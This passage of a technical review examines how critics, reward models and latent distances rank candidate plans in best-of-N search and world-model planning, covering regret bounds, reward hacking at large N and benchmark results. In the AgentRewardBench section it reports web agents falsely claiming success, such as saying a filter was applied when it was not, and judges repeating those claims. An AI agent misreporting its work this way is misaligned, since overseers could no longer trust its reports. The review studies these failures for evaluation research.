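If each of $N$ independent candidates works with probability $p$, at least one works with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is 98.8% for $p$ = 20% and $N$ = 20. But if the critic's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and working plans score 1 point higher on average, the planner chooses a working plan from those 20 only 58% of the time. A perfect critic would fail only when no candidate works, so its failure rate would fall exponentially as $N$ grows. Yano and colleagues show that with normal scores, an imperfect critic's failure rate falls much more slowly.

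Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine coverage and critic error in one bound. They compare the planner with a better benchmark, such as an imaginary proposer that writes only the best 5% of the actual proposer's plans. Their coverage coefficient is

$$\kappa = E_{a \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ gives the benchmark's probability of writing each plan and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the proposer's. The benchmark that writes only the best 5% makes each of those plans 20 times as likely, so $\kappa = 20$. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the typical size of the critic's error on the proposer's plans, measured as the square root of the mean squared error. With values between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

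$$\frac{\kappa}{N} + \bar\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

As N grows, the first term falls because the planner is more likely to draw a good plan, and the second rises because the planner is also more likely to draw one that the critic badly overvalues. For $\kappa = 20$ and $\bar\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is 0.30 at N = 100, 0.24 at N = 250 and 0.51 at N = 2,500. These numbers show only the shape of the curve, since the omitted constants could be large.

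A simple case shows where the second term comes from. Suppose a critic is right about every plan except one useless kind, which makes up one in a thousand of the proposer's plans and always gets the highest score. The planner chooses such a plan whenever one is among the candidates, which happens 2% of the time with 20 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000. The critic's average error is tiny, but best-of-N selects its rare mistakes more often as the number of candidates grows.

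Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do this badly in the worst case. They also prove that no selection method can guarantee regret below $\frac{1}{4}\bar\varepsilon\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is about 0.011 in the example. Best-of-N can come within constant and logarithmic factors of this limit if the benchmark never makes any plan much more likely than the proposer does. The benchmark of the best 5% meets this condition. The coverage term then falls exponentially, and the best N in the simplified calculation drops from about 250 to about 90.

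Huang and colleagues propose *inference-time pessimism* to avoid the decline at large N. The planner chooses at random among plans whose value exceeds a threshold, with a probability proportional to the excess. A single extreme score can no longer determine the choice, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) responds that actual reward models may not make the worst possible errors, so methods could instead adapt to the errors a model does make. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a simpler form of random selection for robots and found a modest benefit, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion.

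VLWM meets some of Huang and colleagues' assumptions. Its proposer can draw independent candidates, and one can measure true success on a scale from 0 to 1. The error $\bar\varepsilon$ would have to include the world model's mistakes as well as the critic's, but this doesn't affect the mathematics. The assumption that scores are numerically close to the true values on the proposer's plans is harder to meet. Preference training doesn't ensure this, and VLWM's critic learned mostly from texts that its proposer didn't write. An engineer could rescale the scores using plans with known outcomes, but a small average error on the training pairs wouldn't be enough to meet the assumption.

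### A guarantee based on pairs

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), a reply to Huang and colleagues, gives the theory that best fits a preference-trained critic. It measures a critic by its *pairwise error* $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the fraction of pairs of the proposer's plans that the critic puts in the wrong order, with ties counted as half an error. It also replaces average value with the true win rate, which is how often the chosen plan is really better than a fresh one from the proposer. Neither quantity depends on the scale of the critic's scores.

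On this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. The part of its regret that comes from the critic is at most about

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\,\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$$

and a second part again falls as coverage improves. This is a more favourable verdict on best-of-N than Huang and colleagues' result, but it is a weak promise for any particular critic. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With 20 candidates, and leaving out constants, the critic would have to misorder no more than about 1% of pairs. The normal critic described earlier misorders 25% and still improves the choice at every N. The bound has to allow for the worst arrangement of errors, in which they fall on the top-ranked plan.

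Win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse a plan is. A planner that usually chooses a slightly better plan but occasionally chooses a disastrous one could have a high win rate. This problem disappears if every plan either succeeds or fails, because in that case win rate and average success rise and fall together.

Sriraman and Block's remedy uses only the order of the scores. The planner draws $N$ candidates, keeps the top fraction $1/M$ and chooses one of those at random. The error term grows with $M$ instead of $N$, so drawing more candidates doesn't worsen the guarantee. When the errors are harmless, however, this method gives a lower average value than choosing the plan with the highest score. In the normal example with 1,000 candidates, the average is 2.29 for the highest-scoring plan and about 1.46 for a random choice from the top 5%.

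To find out whether such caution is worthwhile, one has to look at the plans with the highest scores. Gui and colleagues sort a goal's plans by score and write $Q(u)$ for the average true value at percentile $u$, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. The expected value of best-of-N is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

With 20 candidates, 64% of the weight in this average falls on the top 5% of scores. With 1,000, about the same share falls on the top 0.1%. If $Q$ never decreases, adding candidates never lowers the average. This result doesn't require normal or independent errors, so it can apply to a preference-trained critic if the candidates are independent and the critic rarely gives tied scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives an equation for the N at which the true reward peaks, but solving it also requires knowing the true reward at each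 percentile.

Gui and colleagues estimated this relation for public collections of chatbot answers that a program could check. Harmful downturns near the top were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. They also show that a critic can work well on a small pool and fail on a larger one, because mistakes confined to the top 0.1% of scores hardly affect the result until N approaches 1,000. An engineer who wants to compare 1,000 plans therefore needs to test the critic on pools of at least that size and find out how its top-ranked plans turn out.

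## Tests on fixed plans with known answers

The most direct test of what a critic has learned is to have it score labelled plans and compare its scores with the labels. The test doesn't use the proposer or the world model, so any mistake comes from the critic or the text it reads. For the same reason, a good result doesn't show that the critic can accurately score the rollouts produced during a search.

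### Finding where a plan ends

In their main test of the critic, Chen and colleagues take a plan that achieves its goal and append irrelevant steps to it. The critic scores every prefix, from the first step alone to the whole extended plan. It passes if the prefix with the lowest cost ends exactly where the original plan ended. For example, if a three-step tyre repair is followed by two steps about eggs, a critic that gave the five prefixes the invented costs 1.2, 0.3, −1.1, −0.4 and 0.8 would pass. If the fourth cost were −1.3, the critic would fail, although it would still order most pairs of prefixes correctly. Random guessing succeeds 8.8% of the time, so a typical item has about eleven prefixes.

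One set of 4,410 plans comes from instructional and first-person videos in datasets that the critic did not train on, though the plans were extracted with the same method as its training plans. Another 9,983 come from Open Grounded Planning, an outside collection with household robot tasks and articles from the how-to website WikiHow. These plans list actions without describing states.

For comparison, the researchers used two kinds of model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family that measure how well texts match. An *embedding model* turns the goal and the plan into separate vectors and compares them, which is latent distance applied to text. A *reranker* processes both texts together and rates the match. The table gives the percentage of plans in which each model found the end.

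| Model | Instructional video | First-person video | All video plans | Robot tasks | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 67.8 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 29.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 68.0 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 48.3 |
| VLWM's critic (1B) | 98.4 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 72.9 | 48.3 |

The critic is nearly perfect on plans written in the format it was trained on, and does far better on them than a reranker eight times its size. It does slightly worse on first-person video, probably because its training videos were all instructional. Its advantage shrinks to seven points on the robot tasks and disappears on WikiHow, where it misses the end of more than half the plans. Chen and colleagues suggest that the outside data may be noisy, that the reranker may have seen some of it in training, and that the plans are harder to judge without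 state descriptions.

### What the state descriptions contribute

An ablation gives some evidence on the last of these explanations. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the video plans after removing either the interpretation of the goal or the descriptions of changing states from the critic's input.

| Source of plans | Full input | Without interpretation | Without states |
|---|---|---|---|
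| COIN (instructional) | 97.1 | 96.4 | 91.4 |
| EgoExo4D (first-person) | 95.2 | 94.0 | 82.2 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 (first-person) | 90.1 | 88.6 | 64.0 |
| All video plans | 96.9 | 96.3 | 88.1 |

The interpretation makes little difference, but the state descriptions matter a lot on unfamiliar video. But their absence can't explain most of the failure on WikiHow, because the critic still finds the end of 88.1% of the video plans from the actions alone, 40 percentage points more than on WikiHow. Differences in subject and writing style, or errors in the data, must account for much of the rest.

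The size of the drop is also hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't mention retraining the critic for the ablation. If they only deleted text at test time, the unfamiliar format may have caused some of the drop.

The deleted state descriptions contained remarks on progress as well as physical facts, and the paragraph for the last correct step may make it nearly explicit that the task is done. Because the ablation removed both the remarks and the facts, it can't show which the critic was using. One could find out by deleting only the remarks, or by inserting "the tyre now holds air" after the second step of a five-step repair. If the lowest cost moved to the second step, the critic would be relying on the inserted remark.

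### What irrelevant steps leave untested

Chen and colleagues call the appended steps irrelevant but don't specify where they come from. If they come from unrelated tasks, like the bad continuations in the critic's training pairs, the critic could again succeed just by detecting where the subject changes. The Qwen3 results support this suspicion. The Qwen3 models had no special training in judging plans, yet the best of them found the end in two-thirds of the video plans just by measuring how well the text matched the goal.

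Chatbot reward models can be much better at noticing irrelevant answers than at other kinds of judgement. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested them on sets of four answers, where a random choice is right 25% of the time. The model with the best overall score chose correctly 98.4% of the time when the bad answers were off-topic or otherwise unresponsive to the request, but only 66.3% of the time when they broke a precise instruction in the prompt, such as to avoid the letter "u". A plan for tomato and eggs that adds salt against the cook's wishes makes the second kind of mistake.

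The goal-achievement test has no deliberate examples of such near misses. It also has no unsafe shortcuts, such as removing a tap without turning off the water, or false claims of completion. Neither the test nor the training pairs include relevant steps that undo the work, so a critic that had learned to treat every step about bicycles as progress could still do well on the test.

The test also differs from VLWM's search in that it compares shorter and longer versions of one plan, while the search compares different complete plans, most of which will be on the right subject.

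### Choosing the right order

A second test is closer to that choice because all the candidates are about the same task. *WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldPrediction-PP, a benchmark of 570 items. Each item has a picture from before a task, a picture from after it, and four sequences of video clips. All four sequences contain the same three to ten actions, but only one has them in the right order. The clips show the actions in a different setting from the pictures, so a model can't find the answer by matching backgrounds.

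Two people independently attempted every item, and the benchmark contains only those that both got right, so the perfect human score the paper reports is a result of the selection. The filter is still useful because it should remove many items in which a shuffled order would work just as well. The critic's training pairs did not go through this kind of check.

VLWM's critic can't watch video, so Chen and colleagues had another model describe the pictures and clips in words. The critic then chose the sequence with the lowest cost and was right 45.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best earlier result was 38.1%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024. With 570 items, the 95% margin of error is

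$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.454 \times 0.546}{570}} \approx 0.041$$

or about four percentage points either way. The critic is clearly better than chance and probably better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score has a similar margin. But it still chooses a wrong order more often than the right one. If the costs of right and wrong orders were normally distributed with equal spread, a score of 45.4% would correspond to ordering about 69% of right–wrong pairs correctly.

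Some of the errors probably come from the descriptions. *WorldPrediction* also tested small planners that predict an embedding for each step and choose the sequence closest to the prediction. They scored between 34% and 37% with ordinary inputs, but up to 70.6% with human-written labels. Better descriptions might help VLWM's critic too, although these planners choose by embedding distance and may respond differently. The best of these planners scored 49.2% on the kinds of video it had trained on and about 29% on others, so embedding distance was a poor guide to order in unfamiliar settings.

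The critic scored much higher on irrelevant steps (96.9%) than on order (45.4%), but the inputs were very different. The goal-achievement test used text in the critic's own format, while WorldPrediction-PP used captions of a kind it was not trained on. A fairer comparison would shuffle the actions in VLWM's own plans, have VLWM generate new state descriptions for the shuffled plans, and ask people which orders still worked.

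### Negation

A rollout's outcome can also depend on a single word, as when a patch has or has not bonded to the tube. Text embeddings often represent this difference poorly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to how models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, since opposites tend to appear in similar contexts. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of a headline about polar bears and obesity research. A good embedding should place a paraphrase much closer to the headline than a negated version, but most of the models tested did not.

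The standard test for search engines is NevIR, which pairs two nearly identical passages, such as one with a locked box and one with an unlocked box. Each passage answers one of two queries better than the other passage does. A model must rank the right passage first for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. In *Reproducing NevIR*, Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) confirmed earlier findings that most search models did no better than guessing. They also tested newer models on a second set of queries, which ask for everything except a named thing. The only types that did reasonably well on both sets of queries were rerankers that read the query and passage together and large language models that order a whole list of passages.

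Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, a preprint by five undergraduates, give more recent figures. They compared three ways of ranking the NevIR passages within longer lists of search results:

| Method | Right passage ranked higher, per query | Right for both queries in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a Qwen3-series embedding | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| BGE reranker | 69.8% | 43.4% |
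| Qwen3-14B grading each passage | 77.5% | 59.0% |

The first row shows the effect of ignoring negation. A method that ranks the same passage first for both queries gets exactly one right in each pair, so it scores 50% in the first column and zero in the second. Based on the counts Bian and colleagues report, the embedding-based method got exactly one query right in about 83% of pairs.

This evidence favours VLWM's design over latent distance, because VLWM's critic processes the goal and the rollout together, as a reranker does. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that the text vectors in models that match images to captions contain a consistent signal for "not", and that the models fail on negation because of how they use those vectors. A trained scorer might therefore recover information that a plain distance misses. But Chen and colleagues don't report a negation test for their critic,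 and its edited training pairs add or rearrange whole steps without reversing any statement. Adding some negated sentences to the training data might not be enough, because van den Elsen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one of their negation datasets didn't reliably improve performance on the other.

Bian and colleagues also found a danger in training on pairs alone. They trained a small ranker only to put the right passage of each pair above the wrong one. It did this slightly more often than the embedding-based method (56.6% of the time instead of 52.3%), but the right passage's average position in the whole list fell from 4th to 92nd. The ranker had learned to compare the two passages only with each other, not with the rest of the list. A test on isolated pairs wouldn't reveal this kind of failure. When the researchers retrained the ranker with eight other passages per query, labelled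 as worse than both, the average position recovered to between 3rd and 4th. The ranker used numerical features such as search scores rather than the text itself, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a language model.

### Judging what agents have done

Benchmarks for computer agents contain the realistic failures that VLWM's tests lack. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by language models to carry out tasks on websites, such as buying a product or filtering a table. Experts recorded whether each attempt succeeded, caused side effects or repeated the same actions unnecessarily. The researchers then used 12 automatic judges to assess the attempts on the same points. The judges were language models given written instructions, not critics trained on preference pairs, and they dated from early 2025 or before.

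None of the judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts that each one labeled successful had failed. Many of the errors occurred because the judge relied on the agent's own account. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the agent put a box of cereal in the shopping cart without buying it, and the judge reported a purchase.

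In an ablation, a judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final web page and 60.7% without the screenshot or any other description of that page. This suggests that the judges depended heavily on the agent's own account. The comments on progress in VLWM's rollouts expose its critic to the same risk, and the critic has no actual outcome to check them against because the plan hasn't been carried out yet.

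The judges were even worse at spotting side effects. About 7% of the GPT-4o mini judge's warnings were correct, so a planner that rejected every plan with a warning would mostly reject harmless ones. The judge also missed between a quarter and two-thirds of the real side effects, depending on what it was shown.

A different benchmark with almost the same name, *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), found a similar weakness in models that score the individual steps of an agent's work. GPT-4o was 61.4% accurate overall but only 39.2% accurate on safety questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 57.9% accurate overall but only 22.4% on safety. Both models are old, and newer ones may do much better. The results still show that a respectable average can hide a very poor score on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

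### From benchmark scores to search

Accuracy on a benchmark is more likely to predict usefulness in search when the test closely resembles the search. The best evidence comes from chatbots. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each of many questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects, then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also found that more accurate reward models gave larger gains from best-of-N in mathematics and programming, and *Agent-RewardBench* reports a strong relationship between its scores and search performance on agent tasks.

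Benchmark scores are much less closely related to results when a reward model is used to train another model. In 17 training runs by Malik and colleagues, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results. Results were much worse when the reward model and the model being trained had different starting points, even if the reward model had a high score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Training can push a model towards answers unlike any in the benchmark, whereas best-of-N chooses among answers that the proposer would have written anyway.

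VLWM also uses best-of-N, so a good benchmark could be informative about its search. RewardBench 2 succeeds partly because its answers come mostly from real language models, the reward model has to pick one out of four, and the researchers checked which answers were correct. The goal-achievement test measures a different skill, and WorldPrediction-PP has the right form but includes only one kind of wrong plan. A correlation across 113 reward models is also more useful for choosing between two critics than for predicting how well either one will work, and only one published VLWM critic has scores on these tests.

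A closer match would be to have VLWM propose 20 plans for each of several hundred goals, establish which plans work, and record how often the critic's first choice is one that works. The test would then include VLWM's own near misses and cases where a fluent rollout predicts success for a plan that would fail. Establishing which plans work would take the most work, because for most household tasks someone has to carry them out.

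## Executing the plans that were ranked

In a simulator, finding out which plans work is much cheaper, because a program can return the simulated world to exactly the same state after each attempt. Several research groups have used this to check a planner's scores against real results:

1. Save the state of the simulator when the planner has to make a decision.
2. Record the candidates that the planner considers and the score of each one.
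3. Restore the saved state, execute one candidate and measure the result. Repeat this for every candidate.
4. Compare the order of the scores with the order of the results.

In a kitchen, executing every ranked plan would mean cooking twenty versions of tomato and eggs, each starting with the same cold skillet. The labels record what happened rather than someone's opinion of a written plan, and the candidates can come from the planner's own search. Because the researchers know every result, they can also tell whether a bad choice came from a lack of good candidates, a wrong prediction or a wrong score. Most of these experiments test latent distance, so they are only indirect evidence about critics like VLWM's.

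### Measuring the cost of a wrong choice

In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested two released world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. Both use the same pretrained network to turn images into vectors but predict the next vector differently. A plan's score is essentially its squared latent distance from a goal image.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 144 episodes each. In PointMaze, the agent pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. In Wall, the agent goes through a door to a point in the next room. In MetaWorld, a robot arm moves its gripper to a point beyond a wall. Only JEPA-WM had a suitable version for MetaWorld.

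At the first decision of each episode, Zhang and Li collected four sets of 64 candidates. Two sets came from the first and last rounds of the planner's cross-entropy search. The third contained excerpts from recordings that began in similar states, and the fourth contained simple hand-built movements, such as repeating one action. They executed every candidate for 30 steps and defined its true cost $J$ as its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that still counts as success, so a candidate succeeds if $J$ is below 1.

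To summarize the results, they used *normalized regret*:

$$\text{NR} = \frac{\sum_i \left(J_i(\hat{c}_i) - J_i^*\right)}{\sum_i \left(\bar{J}_i - J_i^*\right)}$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the top-scored candidate in episode $i$, $J_i^*$ is the lowest true cost in the set and $\bar{J}_i$ is the average. The numerator is the total regret of the planner's choices, and the denominator is the regret to expect from choosing at random. A value of 0 means that the planner always picks the best candidate, 1 means that it does no better than chance, and a value above 1 is worse than chance.

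For example, if four candidates have true costs of 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 4 and the planner picks the second, its regret is 1. A random pick has an average regret of 1.5, so the normalized regret for this episode is 0.67. That is better than chance, but the chosen plan fails and the best one would have succeeded.

The table gives the figures for JEPA-WM. The last column comes from a control experiment described below.

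| Task | First round | Last round | Last round, scoring the observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Push-T | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Wall | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| MetaWorld | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

On PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, latent distance beat a random choice on all four sets of candidates with both models. But on PointMaze and Push-T, it ranked plans from the last round of the search much less well than those from the first, and DINO-WM showed the same decline. By the last round, the search has discarded the plans with poor scores, so the remaining plans are similar. Zhang and Li suggest that latent distance is worst at detecting the differences that remain.

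A higher normalized regret doesn't necessarily mean a larger loss. If all the surviving plans are nearly as good as the best one, even a random choice among them loses little.

### Why the last candidates are hard to rank

In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used LeWorldModel on Push-T to compare latent distance with the real final distance from the goal at different stages of a search. The rank correlation was 0.40 among the first random samples, 0.23 halfway through the search and 0.04 among the final elite plans. In the maze experiment by Liu and colleagues, the correlation for plans from a long search was −0.03.

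A condition that Wang and colleagues derive helps to explain the decline. Suppose that the encoder stretches real distances by a factor of at least $\mu$ and at most $L$, and that the world model's final prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$. A plan with real cost $c_i$ is then certain to get a better score than a plan with real cost $c_j$ if

$$\mu\, c_j > L\, c_i + 2\epsilon$$

With $\mu = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a plan with a real cost of 1 is certain to rank ahead of another plan only if the other plan's real cost is above 3. Many pairs of random plans may be that far apart, but few pairs in the final elite are. The condition shows why close plans are hard to order, but we can't use it to predict how often the order will be wrong, because Wang and colleagues did not measure these constants.

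A planner can still succeed when it ranks elite plans badly. Wang and colleagues trained a version of LeWorldModel to also infer an action from the states before and after it, and to predict a demonstrator's action from the current state and the goal. After one pass over the training data, it succeeded on Push-T 92.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the original, even though its rank correlation among elite plans was −0.01. Its correlation among random plans rose from 0.40 to 0.54, which may have helped the search reach a good region.

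A version with only the first additional task had almost the same correlation (0.52) but succeeded just 64.0% of the time, so better ranking of random plans can't be the whole explanation. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

### Successful plans that the planner misses

Zhang and Li also counted how often the last round contained a plan that worked. They compared a small search (5 rounds of 64 samples) with the search settings released with the models (30 rounds of 300). The table gives percentages of episodes for JEPA-WM.

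| Task | Search | Some candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze | Released | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T | Small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T | Released | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall | Small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Wall | Released | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

After the small search on PointMaze, 130 of the 144 episodes had a successful candidate, but the top-scored candidate succeeded in 81. That is 62% of the available successes, a fraction that *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) calls selection recall. A perfect scorer would have raised success by 34 percentage points. On Push-T it would have added only 8 points, because nearly three-quarters of the episodes had no successful candidate.

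After the released search, the top-scored candidate did no better than one drawn at random from the last round. The score was still useful earlier in the search, when it helped determine which candidates reached that round. On Push-T, the larger search raised the success rate of a random last-round candidate from 1.8% to 66.7% with the same score. On PointMaze, the last round still contained a successful plan in 16% of episodes where the top-scored one failed.

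*Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports an experiment in which better scoring would have helped even less. The researchers executed 900 candidates from three rounds of DINO-WM's search on each of 64 tasks. The lowest-cost candidate succeeded on 44 tasks, and always choosing a successful candidate when one existed would have raised this only to 47. Each task also had a known solution. In 17 of the 20 failures, this solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidates, so the planner would have chosen it over them if the search had found it.

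An overall success rate can hide such differences when the planner replans, because replanning gives it a chance to recover from a bad choice. When JEPA-WM's planner replanned after observing the result of each action, it solved about 90% of PointMaze episodes with either search. When it made one plan and carried it out in full, it solved 61.8% with the small search and 77.1% with the released one. These figures differ slightly from those in the table because the planner executes the average of the elite, not the top-scored candidate.

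Replanning also uses more computation, since the planner repeats its search each time. To separate the effect of this extra computation from that of new observations, Zhang and Li compared one large search against replanning with six smaller searches on Push-T, giving each method 1,920 candidates per episode. The single search succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, and replanning succeeded in 52.

### Scoring the observed result

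To separate prediction errors from errors in latent distance, Zhang and Li executed each candidate plan, encoded an image of the state it reached, and measured that encoding's latent distance from the goal. This score doesn't use the world model's prediction, so the remaining regret must come from the encoder and the distance.

Replacing predicted results with observed ones cut normalized regret in the last round from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, so nearly all of the regret came from wrong predictions. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even perfect predictions would hardly have improved the choice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction*, ran the same check on a cube-moving task. The lowest-cost plan worked in 29.2% of 48 cases with predicted results and 50.0% with observed ones. Ranking plans by true physical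 error raised this only to 54.2%, so prediction was the main problem, as on PointMaze.

Whether bad choices seem to come from the world model or from latent distance can depend on which candidates are tested. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) executed 128 candidates from the end of each search. On Push-T with DINO-WM, 49% of the planner's choices were clearly worse than the best candidate in cases where latent distance would have led to a near-best choice with correct predictions. This suggests that the world model was the problem, whereas Zhang and Li's result suggests that the distance was. Zhang and Li's Push-T candidates came from the small search and mostly failed, so latent distance may work better among plans that end near the goal.

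Zhang and Li got a different result on Push-T with scripted pushes, where they measured success by how much of the target area the block covered. The planner picked the best candidate 2.4% of the time using predicted results and 20.7% using observed ones, compared with 5.8% for random ranking. The control can therefore locate the error for one set of candidates and one measure of success, but the finding may not hold for another set.

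In a second control, they scored the observed results against the goal of a different episode. On the last round of PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, this raised normalized regret to 1 or above, as expected if the ranking depended on the goal. But on JEPA-WM's hand-built Push-T plans, regret was 0.38 with the wrong goal and 0.36 with the right one. Some movements are presumably bad for almost any goal, so a score can do well on such a set of plans while nearly ignoring the goal. A good result for VLWM's critic would be easier to trust if it disappeared when testers swapped similar goals, such as tomato and eggs with and without salt.

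MetaWorld was the clearest failure. In the last round, choosing by JEPA-WM's score was statistically indistinguishable from choosing at random, and on excerpts from recordings its normalized regret was 1.99, about twice that of chance. At least one excerpt reached the goal in 38 of the 144 episodes, but the top-scored excerpt never did. Scoring the observed results hardly helped, and using the wrong goal made little further difference. In a separate test with scripted movements, the top-scored plan held the gripper still in 491 of 750 cases. These results cover only one model, run with a smaller search than in its released settings.

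### Learned costs in place of latent distance

If latent distance is the problem, a learned cost function may correct it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, using TwoRoom, where an agent has to go through a doorway to move between two rooms. They left LeWorldModel unchanged and trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two states. The network learned from pairs of moments in the same recording, labelled with the time between them, so no one had to judge which plan was better.

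In 100 episodes with distant goals, the planner succeeded 7.0% of the time with latent distance and 96.7% with the learned cost. It never succeeded with a cost from the same network trained on shuffled labels. Li and colleagues also executed a fixed set of candidate plans to check that the ranking had improved. The rank correlation between the cost and the true walking distance rose from 0.02 to 0.73, and the best candidate moved from the 32nd percentile of the ranking to the 4th.

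The vectors already contained the information needed for the choice. A linear formula could recover the agent's position from them almost perfectly, but position accounted for less than 1% of the squared latent distance. On a related test, the planner succeeded in 90.8% of episodes when it measured distance only along the directions that encode position, and in 1.7% when it used only the other directions.

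The choice of training pairs mattered just as much. On the same test, planning with a cost trained on pairs from the full length of the recordings succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 36.7% for one trained on pairs at most 50 steps apart. VLWM's critic could have a similar weakness, since its progress pairs never compare different routes to a goal. In another test, a cost trained on recordings that rarely showed the doorway had 0% success, and adding more doorway examples raised this to 100%.

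Better ranking helped much less on Push-T. Li and colleagues combined latent distance with a cost trained on positions recorded by the simulator. This greatly improved the ranking in the two harder settings, but success rose only from 40.0% to 52.7% in one and from 16.0% to 22.0% in the other.

Zhang and Li found no gain in success. They rebuilt the reachability cost for PointMaze in two versions. On fixed sets of candidates from 96 starting states, average regret was 2.64 with latent distance and 1.33 and 1.72 with the new costs. In 48 episodes with a single small search, however, the original planner succeeded 33 times, while the planners that reranked its candidates with the new costs succeeded 28 and 27 times. The drop could be chance, but the better ranking clearly didn't produce a large improvement.

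Part of the reason is that the regret on the fixed candidates counted the ball's final velocity as well as its position, while an episode's success depended only on position. The researchers looked at 28 cases in which the original planner succeeded and the first version, used either to rerank the candidates or to guide the search, failed. In 25 of them, the first version's choice ended closer to the goal when velocity was counted along with position, but no closer in position alone.

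Another scorer, trained for Push-T, predicted how much of the target the block would cover. Choosing plans with it achieved about half of the improvement in coverage that perfect choices would have, but the planner succeeded in 0 of 48 episodes with or without it. Success required covering 95% of the target, and no candidate plan in the training set did so, which suggests that the main problem was a lack of good enough candidates.

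### Which prediction errors matter

Improving the world model's predictions doesn't always improve the planner's choices. Lu and colleagues trained several released models further, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, by up to 30%. With one method on a cube-moving task, the error fell by 23%, but the planner's choices didn't measurably improve. On Push-T with DINO-WM, a similar reduction in error closed 57% of the gap between the planner's choices and those it would have made with perfect predictions.

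An error that all the candidates share doesn't change their order, as the theoretical bound on regret implies. To measure only the errors that can change it, Lu and colleagues take the costs of the real outcomes and fit the predicted costs to them as well as possible by shifting and rescaling. The size of the misfit that remains is

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between predicted and real costs among the candidates in one situation. (If the correlation is negative, they set the value to 1.) A rise in the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the misfit from 0.8 to 0.6. Across the 18 combinations, reductions in this misfit had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the planner's choices, compared with 0.61 for reductions in ordinary prediction error. The measure would suit a preference-trained critic because it ignores the arbitrary constant and scale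 of the costs, but it needs a numerical true cost for comparison.

Lu and colleagues also averaged the scores of three separately trained copies of a model, adding a penalty where the copies disagreed. They first standardized each copy's scores across the candidates, which would also remove the arbitrary constants in preference-trained critics' scores. The combined score led to better choices than a single copy's score in 12 of the 18 combinations. In one Push-T experiment, it raised closed-loop success from 89.6% to 92.0%, while tripling the number of candidates for a single copy left success at 89.3%. Over nine planned comparisons, though, the average gain was only half a percentage point. The copies mostly made the same errors, which averaging can't remove.

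### A critic that reads text

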